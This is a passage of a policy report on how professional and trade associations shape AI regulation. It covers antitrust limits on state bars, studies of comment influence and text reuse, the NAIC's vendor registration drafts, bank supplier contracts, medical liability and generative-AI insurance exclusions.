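Federal antitrust law limits how far a profession can go to keep outsiders from doing its work. In North Carolina, dentists complained that beauty salons and mall kiosks were whitening teeth at low prices. The state's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the non-dentists left the market. The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unlawfully suppressing competition. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was exempt from antitrust law.

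In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that when people active in an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, must actually review their substance rather than merely be able to, and must not work in the market the board regulates.

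A state bar run by practising lawyers would take the same risk if, without such supervision, it ordered an AI company to stop advising the public. Months after the ruling, the document company LegalZoom brought an antitrust suit against the North Carolina State Bar, with which it had argued for years. They settled in 2015, and in 2016 the legislature allowed interactive legal software on conditions that include having a lawyer licensed in North Carolina review the templates and barring the provider from disclaiming liability. These conditions protect customers better than the notice that Texas requires, and they still allow companies to sell the product.

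The ruling gives a bar that wants to restrict chatbots good reason to ask a court or legislature to do it, as the New York committee did. A state supreme court that adopts a rule acts as the state itself, so antitrust law does not apply to its decision. Antitrust law also does not stop an association from lobbying for a statute, even one that shuts out its members' rivals.

### England's narrower monopoly

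European bars have also relied on existing duties. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe published a guide to generative AI in 2025 that covers confidentiality, competence and independence. England and Wales differ from the United States more in who may offer legal services. The Law Society represents solicitors and gives them practical guidance on AI, while a separate body, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, regulates them. Only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation, so a company can offer general legal advice through a chatbot without being a law firm. Garfield AI applied to become a regulated firm so that it could help businesses recover small debts through the courts, and the authority approved it in 2025. Its system must get the client's approval before each step and may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for its work.

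### What the rules cost, and whom

The bar opinions leave nearly all the work to lawyers, who study the tool, read its terms, check its output and keep records. Vendors and developers have no direct obligations to the bar, although a vendor that cannot explain how it handles data may lose customers. California suggests that some lawyers consult security experts, which a large firm can do more easily than a lawyer working alone. Alabama's advice to prefer business versions of AI tools may steer lawyers towards large suppliers.

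The opinions contain no exemption for small firms. The most important exemption is in the New York bill, which would exempt developers from liability for chatbots that other companies build on their licensed models. A start-up that built a legal chatbot on a model licensed from OpenAI would be liable for the chatbot's advice, but OpenAI would not. OpenAI would still be liable for ChatGPT, because it operates ChatGPT itself.

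When a lawyer files an invented citation, the court fines the lawyer, but the client may lose the case and then have to sue for malpractice. Someone who relied only on a chatbot has no malpractice claim and needs another legal ground to recover from the chatbot's company. The New York bill would provide one, but it would also discourage companies from offering useful answers.

The guidance does little to keep newcomers out, since any vendor may sell to lawyers. The main barrier is the rules on unauthorised practice, under which a company may sell its product to the profession but takes a legal risk if it offers the same help directly to the public. These rules work much like the physicians' demand to direct all clinical AI.

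## How much of what associations ask for reaches the final rule

The influence of associations on a final rule is hard to measure because the reason for a revision usually isn't public, even when the draft, the comment letters and the revised text are. When the State Bar of California softened its proposals on AI, for example, it credited public comments without saying whose.

### Why influence is hard to measure

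Even when a final rule includes a change that a trade association requested, officials may have already planned to make it. That doubt applies to the insurers' edits to the 2023 bulletin and even more to the 2026 bank guidance.

An association can also get what it wants before a rule is drafted. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski point out that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposed rule, when they most need information from outsiders and are most open to alternatives. Scholars have barely studied this stage. If an industry lawyer persuades an official by phone to leave out a testing requirement, comparing drafts later won't reveal the lawyer's influence, because the requirement never appears in one.

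Counting granted requests can also understate an association's success, because associations may ask for more than they expect to get. One that wins three requests out of ten may have got everything it really wanted.

Rossi and Stack (2023) write that regulated firms and other business interests often dominate the substantive comments on a federal proposal. In many rulemakings, no individual citizen or public interest group comments at all. According to research described in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send enormous ones that seem aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. Those comments may help in court even if the agency rejects them.

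### Who brings evidence to federal AI dockets

The best evidence on AI so far covers what associations send to the government, not what they get back. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 federal dockets, the public files where agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets came from ten agencies, dealt closely with AI, and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The study started with 13,698 comments and excluded those shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

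A language model then extracted the citations. On comments the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the labelled items, depending on the type, and 80 to 82 percent of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and the commenters into six groups. Longer comments cite more, so they compared comments of equal length across groups. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

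The table shows how often four groups cited each kind of source, where 1.0 is the rate for businesses. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research | Legal | Government | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
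| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* | 1.6* | 1.5* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* | 3.4 | 1.6* |

In the researchers' model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, and one from a trade association or coalition cites between six and seven. The gap is widest for legal sources, but the estimate is rough. Associations and coalitions could plausibly cite anywhere from 2.1 to 5.4 times as many legal sources as businesses do. Legal sources made up only about 6 percent of all citations, so even a high ratio means few additional citations.

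Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the labour, with firms relying on informal sources in their comments and associations citing laws and government documents. This is plausible, because one association lawyer can serve hundreds of members, and each member knows its own products best. The life insurers' objection to the word "bias" fits this pattern, since it relied on the term "unfair discrimination" in state law. But the researchers did not match firms with their associations, so they could not tell whether any had coordinated. Associations might cite more law simply because they employ more lawyers. Their category of associations also includes coalitions that this report does not count as trade associations.

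The study partly tested "information capture", the idea that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. The researchers found little evidence that public comments alone work this way, because businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. Commenters of all kinds cited their own organisations' work, but 38 of the 779 organisations in that analysis accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Six of the 38 were trade associations or coalitions, and 13 were civil society organisations.

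That is reasonable evidence against one version of the worry, but counting citations misses information that companies provide without citing anything, such as descriptions of their own product tests. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, where a company might put its data.

The study cannot show whether any of this evidence helped commenters get what they asked for. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their citations or whether officials relied on them, and many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

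### Whether legal arguments change rules

Research on other rulemaking is mixed. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* summarises work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, who found that agencies were more likely to use text from wealthier organisations' comments. For each legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of its words appeared in the final rule. Companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms per comment, against about 100 for smaller companies. The researchers conclude that wealthier organisations can pay for more sophisticated comments, and that this explains much of the bias in rulemaking. If so, associations may help small firms mainly by letting them share the cost of expert drafting.

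The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* covers rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They granted more than half of the requests for clearer language alone, but significantly fewer of those for a change in policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis received much more detailed replies than others, yet rarely led to a policy change.

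Both findings can be true, because an agency can borrow a commenter's words to clarify a provision without changing what it requires. Legal citations may also be a sign that a commenter is well funded and has other ways to persuade officials.

### Influence on federal rules in general

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to change final rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. Earlier studies had found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence over rules.

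*Hearing, not heeding* (Love, 2026) distinguishes between agencies acknowledging a comment and changing a rule in response to it. A federal rule comes with a long preamble, in which the agency explains its reasoning and answers comments, but only the regulatory text is legally binding. Love used software to track changes in the binding text of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments were not accompanied by a change in response. Agencies regularly cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups.

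According to Love, agencies cite comments to protect themselves in court. Levin (2025) traces how judges came to require agencies to answer comments. For decades, courts considered whether an agency had done so when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described answering comments as a separate procedural duty. An agency may therefore cite an association throughout a rule's preamble out of legal caution, even if the association did not persuade the agency's policy staff.

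An association that liked the proposal and wanted it left alone would have won if nothing changed, so Love's figure does not mean that commenters lose two-thirds of the time. The remaining third could still favour business, so Love's result is compatible with Yackee and Yackee's.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) looked at individual duties instead of whole rules. They used a language model to extract each duty from the proposed and final texts of 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings, then matched the duties to 70,075 comments. The software found comments addressing only 684 of the 12,243 proposed duties, but the EPA revised or dropped about 6,300. Even if those included all 684, nearly nine in ten of the changes were to duties that no matched comment addressed. The software may have missed some comments, but probably not enough for most of the changed duties to have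 drawn one.

The EPA revised 69 percent of the duties that five or more commenters addressed, and 52 percent of the rest. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference could have been due to chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed a duty also made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised it. Other factors, such as White House review, deadlines, lawsuits and reconsideration by agency staff, may explain most of the changes, so attributing every revision to comments could greatly overstate commenters' influence.

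These results apply only loosely to the rules that sector associations write for AI. The NAIC and a bar's ethics committee are not federal agencies and do not have the same duty to answer comments. They also have smaller staffs than the EPA, which may make them more willing to accept wording that someone else has drafted.

### How software finds copied text

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by looking for an association's own words in the final text. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) did this for state bills in *Text as Policy*, using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It lines up two texts word by word and finds the stretch with the highest score. Matching words add points, while mismatched words and gaps, where one text has a word the other lacks, subtract them. The algorithm can so recognise a copied passage even after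 someone has edited it.

In the following invented example, the top row is an association's model bill and the second row is a state's bill. A match adds 3 points, and a mismatch or gap subtracts 2.

| An | insurer | shall | test | each | (gap) | model | annually | for | unfair | discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An | insurer | must | test | each | high-risk | model | (gap) | for | unfair | discrimination |
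| +3 | +3 | −2 | +3 | +3 | −2 | +3 | −2 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Eight matches add 24 points, and one mismatch and two gaps subtract 6, so the score is 18. A search for exact copies would have found no run longer than three words.

The score does not measure how much the edits matter. The state has dropped the annual deadline and exempted every model that is not high-risk, which could remove most of the work. Changing "must" to "may" in the state's bill would make the test optional but leave the score at 18.

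Bills also share a lot of standard language, such as "Be it enacted by the Senate". Linder and colleagues reduce the scores of passages that resemble many others. They compare the vocabulary of each matched passage with that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the average:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − average similarity)

If the insurance clause had an average similarity of 0.1, its score would fall only from 18 to 16.2. If a routine opening also started at 18 but had an average similarity of 0.7, its score would fall to 5.4.

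Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Comparing every pair of bills would have taken too much computing, so they compared each bill with the 500 most similar. This produced about 225 million pairs, of which about 43,000 scored above 1,000.

To estimate the error rates, they used lists of related bills compiled by the National Conference of State Legislatures and tested whether the software could tell which of about 490,000 pairs of bills came from the same list. Very few of the pairs that scored well above 100 were false matches, so precision was high. But at those scores recall, the share of true pairs that the software found, was close to zero. A lower threshold finds more related bills but also more false matches. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.17, compared with 0.15 for a simpler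 comparison of vocabulary and 0.06 for guessing.

A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills are related, but a low score is only weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the comparison usually misses cases where an association persuades a legislator to adopt its idea in different words.

Fan and Yao found a similar weakness in a different method, which compares the overall meaning of sentences. Their software classified 58 of 116 much-discussed EPA duties as lightly edited. The researchers then read the texts without seeing the software's labels and judged only 15 to be light edits, based on whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. Such software can underrate small insertions like the NAIC's phrase "where appropriate and available."

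Newer methods learn from human judgments. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) trained models on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes. Such models may help recognize paraphrases, but a person still has to judge how a changed word affects the meaning.

### Model bills in state legislatures

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings state legislators together with corporate lobbyists and donors, and has a reputation as a prolific "bill mill" (LSE, 2015). It covers many industries and has legislators as members, so it is not a trade association, but it takes the same route to legislation as an association that offers a model bill.

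For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin digitised nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group and compared them with state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. Having the original proposals is a great advantage, because readers can't tell who wrote the first of two similar bills just by comparing them.

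In a later and wider search, the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and the Arizona Republic spent two years comparing legislation across the country and found copied bills in every state. Splinter's *State Politics Are Completely Broken* reports that at least 10,000 bills were copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that industry groups promoted more than 4,000 of them. USA Today reported that more than 2,100 of the 10,000 became law, or about one in five. That rate alone does not show that copying helps a bill pass, since many ordinary bills pass too. The count also leaves out model bills that legislators rewrote heavily.

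Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that legislators rely more on business proposals when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathise with business. AI is a demanding subject for a part-time legislature with few staff, so associations' drafts may be most likely to be adopted there.

A match also needs careful reading, because two texts may share words that both took from a third. For example, software might link Texas's SB 815 to the physicians' brief because both use "adverse determination", a term that was already in Texas insurance law.

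### Seventeen interviews about capture

Copied text does not show influence exerted through meetings, reputation or control of the agenda. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had watched AI policy being made, mostly Americans from government, research and civil society. The interviews were anonymous, took place in January and February 2024, and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most and what was missing.

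Agenda-setting, meaning steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and joining formal consultations, came up in 13. Interviewees also mentioned influence over academic research (10), managing the information that reaches officials (9), officials' deference to prestigious companies (7) and influence over the media (7). Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, rather than the strict rules against newcomers that Stigler described.

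Most of the interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring it captured while the debate continues. The interviews are useful for deciding where to look, but they record impressions. The table may have prompted some answers, and the companies had no chance to give their own account. The interviews also focused on general-purpose AI, so insurers' and physicians' associations may work differently.

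Later research has added examples without settling how common capture is. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most frequent narrative used to justify them was that regulation stifles innovation. But reporters choose stories that are newsworthy, and the researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

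### What a convincing test would need

A good test of associations' influence would start with dated drafts, including those officials wrote before releasing anything to the public. Without these drafts, nobody can tell whether an association made its request before officials wrote the similar wording. The NAIC and the State Bar of California publish successive drafts, but the Treasury released only the finished version of the banks' framework.

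Researchers would also need every comment, including the unsuccessful ones and those asking for no change. They could follow *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns that took a random sample of federal rules and judged by hand whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought. For AI rules, the people making that judgment should not know who made each request. Fan and Yao's question of whether a company would have to behave differently is a good standard, since their two readers agreed on 96 percent of cases.

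Meeting records would cover some of what letters leave out. They should list dates, participants and subjects, and include any text the participants exchanged. They would still miss informal conversations, so a finding that an association had no influence would be less certain than a finding that it had some.

The hardest part of measuring associations' influence is estimating how many of the changes they requested officials would have made anyway. If associations ask for 40 changes and get 12, their success rate is 30 percent. Researchers could list 40 similar changes that nobody requested and count how many appear in the final text. If 8 do, or 20 percent, the requests may account for a difference of 10 percentage points. With so few clauses, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −9 to 29 points, so the requests might have had no effect. With 400 clauses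 in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 4 and 16 points, though this optimistically assumes that decisions on different clauses are independent. A single bulletin or court rule therefore has too few clauses to show whether the requests had an effect.

Researchers could also compare what happens to a model bill in states where an association campaigned for it and in states where it did not. The association will probably choose states where it expects to win, so researchers would need to compare states with similar politics, existing laws and legislative staff.

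Even a clear effect on a rule's text would not prove capture. Carpenter has argued that showing a rule matches one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture, and Wei and colleagues define it as requiring both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest. The insurers were right that the NAIC's definition of bias covered lawful pricing, so removing the definition could have been a good decision even if their letters caused the removal. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so researchers would have to say in advance which outcomes they count as harmful. For a rule on insurers' AI, they might choose wrongful refusals of care and compare how many patients win appeals before and after the change.

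## What the proposals require of companies that build AI models

Insurers, banks and doctors answer to regulators and customers for tools that other companies built, so their associations have a reason to want rules that make those companies test more, disclose more and pay when a tool fails. Yet when state insurance regulators proposed in December 2025 that vendors be required to register, most of the insurers' associations that commented opposed it because they feared that vendors would stop selling to insurers.

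### The plan to register insurers' vendors

The NAIC's 2023 bulletin leaves each insurer to get information from its vendors by contract. Officials from five states drafted the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), which would have let regulators go to vendors directly. A vendor would have had to register before insurers could use its data or models in work that directly affects consumers. The draft covered pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and utilisation review, in which a health insurer checks whether care is necessary.

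To register, a vendor would describe its governance programme for developing and testing models, tracing the origin of data, controlling changes and fixing defects. Regulators would assess the programme before completing the registration. The vendor would also agree to hand over model documentation, test results and change logs on request. Each year, a senior officer would attest that the programme worked and complied with state insurance law. A state could also review a particular model, for example because its methods were opaque or customers had complained, and then approve, restrict or reject it.

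At an August 2026 meeting, Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department explained why regulators wanted this access (NAIC, *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes*, 2026). His state has some 7,000 property and casualty rate filings. The insurers that submit them do not see their vendors' data sets or model details, so they may be unable to answer a regulator's questions about their own prices.

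The NAIC working group received 23 comment letters on the draft. In March it agreed to start with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). In July it released the *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), which is much narrower than the draft.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six functions, in all lines of insurance | Pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, with other functions possible later |
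| Registration | Compulsory before insurers use the product | Voluntary, through one registry that the NAIC runs |
| Governance | Regulators approve the vendor's programme | Vendors document a programme consistent with the 2023 bulletin; no approval step |
| Annual attestation | A senior officer vouches for governance and legal compliance | A senior leader with technical expertise does the same |
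| Regulators' access | Vendors agree to supply information on request | Registered vendors commit to answer by set deadlines |
| If a vendor refuses | A state may disallow its models | A state may bar insurers from using its data or models |
| Confidentiality | The same protection that insurers receive | The NAIC shares information marked confidential only with states that can keep it so |

The registry is voluntary, but if an insurer uses a vendor's model to set prices, the insurer or the vendor must file that model when a regulator asks, even if the vendor has not registered. A vendor that refuses to answer questions could lose every insurer in the state as a customer. In August, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association questioned whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute had asked in July why registration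 should not be required if it helps both regulators and insurers.

### Why insurers defended their suppliers

In *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), a letter on the December draft, the American Council of Life Insurers called compulsory registration unnecessary and doubted that any state insurance code allowed it. It proposed voluntary registration for vendors of AI models used in pricing, underwriting and claims, but not for data vendors. Registration would recognise that a vendor managed AI well, and insurers could still buy from unregistered vendors. The council warned that vendors of general technology might leave the insurance market rather than accept more regulation.

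The regulators made registration voluntary but still covered data vendors. They also left out life insurance for now, going further than life insurers had requested. Limiting the scope to pricing and underwriting more closely matches the letters from the mutual insurers' association and from Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Unusually, officials partly explained the change. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, said it had narrowed the scope after receiving comments and deliberating. He also cited the states' experience with vendors' filings in this area.

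Some insurance trade groups tried to shift work from insurers to their suppliers. The Committee of Annuity Insurers wanted its members to rely on a regulator's approval of a vendor instead of paying for their own checks, and expected them to be protected from liability if a vendor broke the registration rules. AHIP suggested letting insurers use approved vendors without further review. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked for standard disclosures from developers and for warnings when regulators had concerns about a tool.

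Under the regulators' July draft, an insurer must still test and monitor a registered vendor's model and take responsibility for the result. Maryland's department had suggested saying more clearly that states could penalise an insurer when its vendor was late with data or an attestation.

Insurers' associations wanted to get more information from vendors and do less checking themselves, but without losing products. The risk of losing them depends on how much a vendor relies on insurers' business. Eversman recalled that when some vendors of car-claims software wanted to merge in about 2003, one told the Federal Trade Commission that insurers had too much economic power over it for anticompetitive conduct to be possible. A company that sells only to insurers will probably register, but a frontier developer that earns little from insurance can more easily stop selling to them.

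### Vendors' objections and the case for the plan

Vendors objected most to the attestation. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which analyses risks to buildings, said that no officer could swear that a product complied with the law in every state where insurers used it, because the vendor does not choose which rating plan a score goes into. He was willing to attest that the product was compliant as licensed. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that vendors have far more staff than regulators do and should take responsibility for what they develop. Rehor's version would address much of Chou's concern, because the vendor would vouch for how it built and tested the score, and the insurer for how it used it.

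Confidentiality is harder to settle because the states, unlike the NAIC, are subject to open records laws. An actuary at Missouri's department could not identify a law that would let the state keep vendors' information secret. The consulting firm Milliman pointed out that a leak could hurt a vendor more than an insurer, since a vendor's models may be its main asset. Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026) describes a sensible proposal from Nevada regulators. A model's mathematics and weightings would stay confidential, but consumers could learn that an insurer had used a vendor's model on them and what data went into it, so that they could correct mistakes.

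The objection about the volume of registrations became much weaker between the drafts. Verisk's subsidiary had calculated more than 43,000 registrations by multiplying the roughly 800 technology firms at an insurance conference by 54 jurisdictions. With one shared registry, the same firms would need about 800.

Several companies asked for exemptions. MIB, which supplies life insurers with information for underwriting, argued that federal law on consumer reports already requires it to be accurate and to correct errors. LexisNexis Risk Solutions wanted all data vendors exempted, and Verisk's subsidiary wanted to exclude companies that pass on government records unchanged. The NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) includes an example that counts against that last request. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described a vendor that supplied driving violations from several states'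 motor vehicle departments. Insurers used the records without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law, so even unaltered records could lead to a wrong price.

Consumer representatives proposed broader registration than either draft, covering every data or model vendor that does business with an insurer, whatever its size. They argued that neither party may know at the outset how the insurer will use the product. They compared registration to the forms that companies already fill in when they take on a new client. Mary Block of Vermont reminded the critics in August that the project had begun after insurers and vendors complained about the lack of a uniform system.

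The case for better access is strong, because an insurer cannot give regulators information it has never seen. But the July draft does not specify who will evaluate the documents regulators receive. Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, an AI governance company, said the draft read more like a structured repository than an active review, and Lapham agreed. In August, Lapham hoped to finish the final version in time for the NAIC's autumn meeting.

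### A general-purpose model inside a vendor's product

AHIP asked the regulators to exempt general-purpose models if the definition of vendors stayed broad. It named ChatGPT and Gemini and predicted that their providers would not want to register. The American InsurTech Council proposed exempting companies that do less than a quarter of their business with insurers, a group that probably includes every frontier developer.

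Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models as well as its own, wanted the requirements to cover only providers that had created or co-developed a model for insurers' high-risk uses. It offers more than 11,000 models through one cloud service, and insurers often get a model inside another company's software. Microsoft said it therefore could not know which models insurers used to help set premiums.

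The July draft contains none of these exemptions, but its definition of a pricing model has a similar effect. The definition covers only models built to develop rates, premiums or rating factors, and general-purpose language models are not built for that. The definition of pricing data is wider, because it includes the output of other third-party models when that output feeds a pricing model. Lapham said it captures chains of models.

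Suppose a vendor sells home insurers a roof-condition score. It sends photographs and inspection reports to a frontier developer's model, which returns a written description. The vendor's own software turns the description into a score from 1 to 10, and the insurer's pricing model uses the score. The score is pricing data, so the framework covers the vendor.

It is less clear whether the frontier developer counts as a data vendor. Its model's description of the roof also affects a price, but a data vendor is a company that develops or distributes data "for use" in developing rates. The developer can argue that it sold a general service, which the customer chose to apply to roofs. That seems the more natural reading, though the NAIC could settle the question by adding a sentence.

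In practice, regulators would question the roof-score vendor, which can pass on only what the developer has told it. If the vendor's answers are inadequate, the state can bar insurers from using the score. The vendor then loses its market in that state and the insurers lose a tool, while the developer loses some usage fees.

Microsoft is right that an insurer knows more than a developer about how the insurer uses the developer's model. That argument is weaker for things only the developer knows, such as the model's training data, which tests it failed and when an update changed its behaviour. Microsoft accepted that providers should document their models, and offered contractual audit rights, including examinations by financial regulators. It also suggested that insurers keep their own registers of vendors and high-risk uses.

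Microsoft went too far in calling direct supervision of technology suppliers unprecedented. The Bank Service Company Act already lets American bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical, including a Microsoft subsidiary designated in November 2025. Neither law requires AI models to be registered, but both give regulators direct authority over some of the banks' suppliers.

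### Banks' terms for AI suppliers

Banks mostly rely on contracts to set requirements for AI companies. In joint guidance issued in 2023, the federal bank regulators told banks to investigate suppliers of all kinds before signing and to negotiate terms on audits, subcontractors, data and security incidents. The bank remains responsible for the outcome. The industry's own AI framework adds questions about training data and the handling of customers' information.

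Financial firms have also asked for AI vendors to disclose information about their models in a standard format. The Treasury's March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity in finance proposed a label similar to the nutrition label on food. It would show what data a vendor's generative model was trained on, where that data came from, and what happens to any data the bank submits. With such a label, a small bank would not have to negotiate for information that a large bank can demand.

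A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A bank may secure the right to audit its chatbot vendor, but the vendor may have accepted a frontier developer's standard terms, which give it no right to inspect the model. In that case, the bank can't audit the developer. The bank can ask the vendor to negotiate harder, choose a different product, or limit what the chatbot may do.

Developers also use contracts to shift duties to their customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to provide tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. This term resembles the physicians' demand for human control, but it also protects OpenAI, which can point to the breach if a health company ignores the term and a patient sues.

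### Faults that a physician cannot detect

The American Medical Association makes the most direct demand on developers. Its policy since 2019 has been that whoever can best prevent a harm should be liable for it, a principle it included in its letter to Washington's medical commission. Under that policy, the developer of an autonomous system that screens, diagnoses or treats patients should accept liability for the system's failures and carry insurance for them. An employer should also be liable if it forces doctors to use a tool and so prevents them from reducing its risks.

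Suppose a tool marks urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them first. After an update, it begins to miss a rare type of bleed, and the radiologist, who sees no warning, reads one such scan four hours late. Reading the scan more carefully would not have revealed the fault, but the company that issued the update could have tested it on old cases, so it makes sense for that company to pay.

The policy is less precise about which company is the developer. The scan tool may run on another company's general-purpose model. If the vendor failed to test an update that the frontier developer released with a clear warning, it would make more sense to hold the vendor liable. If the frontier developer changed the model without notice, the vendor could fairly try to recover money from that developer, although their contract may limit the amount.

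At least one company has accepted the association's terms. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous system that looks for diabetic eye disease, has said that it takes on liability for the system's diagnoses. It can estimate its losses because it sells one product for one disease. A frontier developer whose model answers questions on every disease would find its losses much harder to estimate.

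Other authorities have placed more of the responsibility on users. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and accountable for resulting harm. The same year, the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals, insurers and doctors that take federal health money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. The rule did not put a matching duty on developers.

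### Technology associations and the statutes

Technology associations want lawmakers to divide duties by role. BSA, a trade association of business software companies including Microsoft, argues that developers and deployers should each be responsible only for what they know and control. A developer would document a model's abilities and limits, and a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, would assess its own use of the model. The principle is sound, and it is close to the AMA's idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. But BSA and the AMA differ over faults that nobody foresaw, because BSA's members would rather not cover their customers' losses from them.

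Legislatures have taken something from both sides, though there is little evidence that any of these associations decided the outcome:

- The EU AI Act supports deployers on disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build products on them, whatever their contracts provide.
- The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law.
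- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that somebody else was at fault.
- Texas's AI law, in force since the same month, is kinder to developers. It protects them from liability under the act when another person uses their system for a purpose that the act prohibits.

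Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, shows how deployers can gain from a law that applies across industries. It required developers of high-risk systems to give their customers documentation, and deployers to assess risks. But it treated insurers already subject to the state's insurance law on algorithms as compliant, along with banks under equivalent federal or state supervision.

### Insurance policies as private rules

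Insurers can also influence how other businesses use AI by refusing to cover it. Insurance Services Office, the Verisk subsidiary that asked the NAIC for a narrower framework, also writes standard policy wording that many American property and casualty insurers use. It files the wording with state regulators, and each insurer decides what to include in its own policies. A business that cannot buy cover for an activity may have to stop it, even though no legislature voted on the exclusion.

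In January 2026 the office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that pays when a business injures a customer, damages property, or commits certain wrongs such as libel. One version removes cover for all three kinds of claim if they arise from generative AI. A second removes cover only for libel and similar injuries, including some copyright claims over advertisements. A third applies to separate policies for products and completed work. The exclusions define generative AI as systems that learn from data and can create content such as text, images or code, so a conventional scoring model should fall outside the definition.

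Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. He wins $300,000, and the shop spends $80,000 on its defence. The shop's general liability policy would normally pay most of this. With the broad exclusion, the shop has to pay the $380,000 itself and try to recover it from the chatbot's vendor. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $12,000, the shop must cover the remaining $368,000. If that bankrupts the shop, the customer bears part of the loss.

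The frontier developer whose model generated the advice has a contract with the vendor, not with the shop. The customer could sue the developer directly, but he would need to show that the model was defective or the developer careless. The exclusion leaves the developer's legal duties unchanged but removes the shop's insurer, which would have had the money and lawyers to pursue the vendor and the developer after paying the claim.

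Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute exclusion" for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could include the use of a spam filter.

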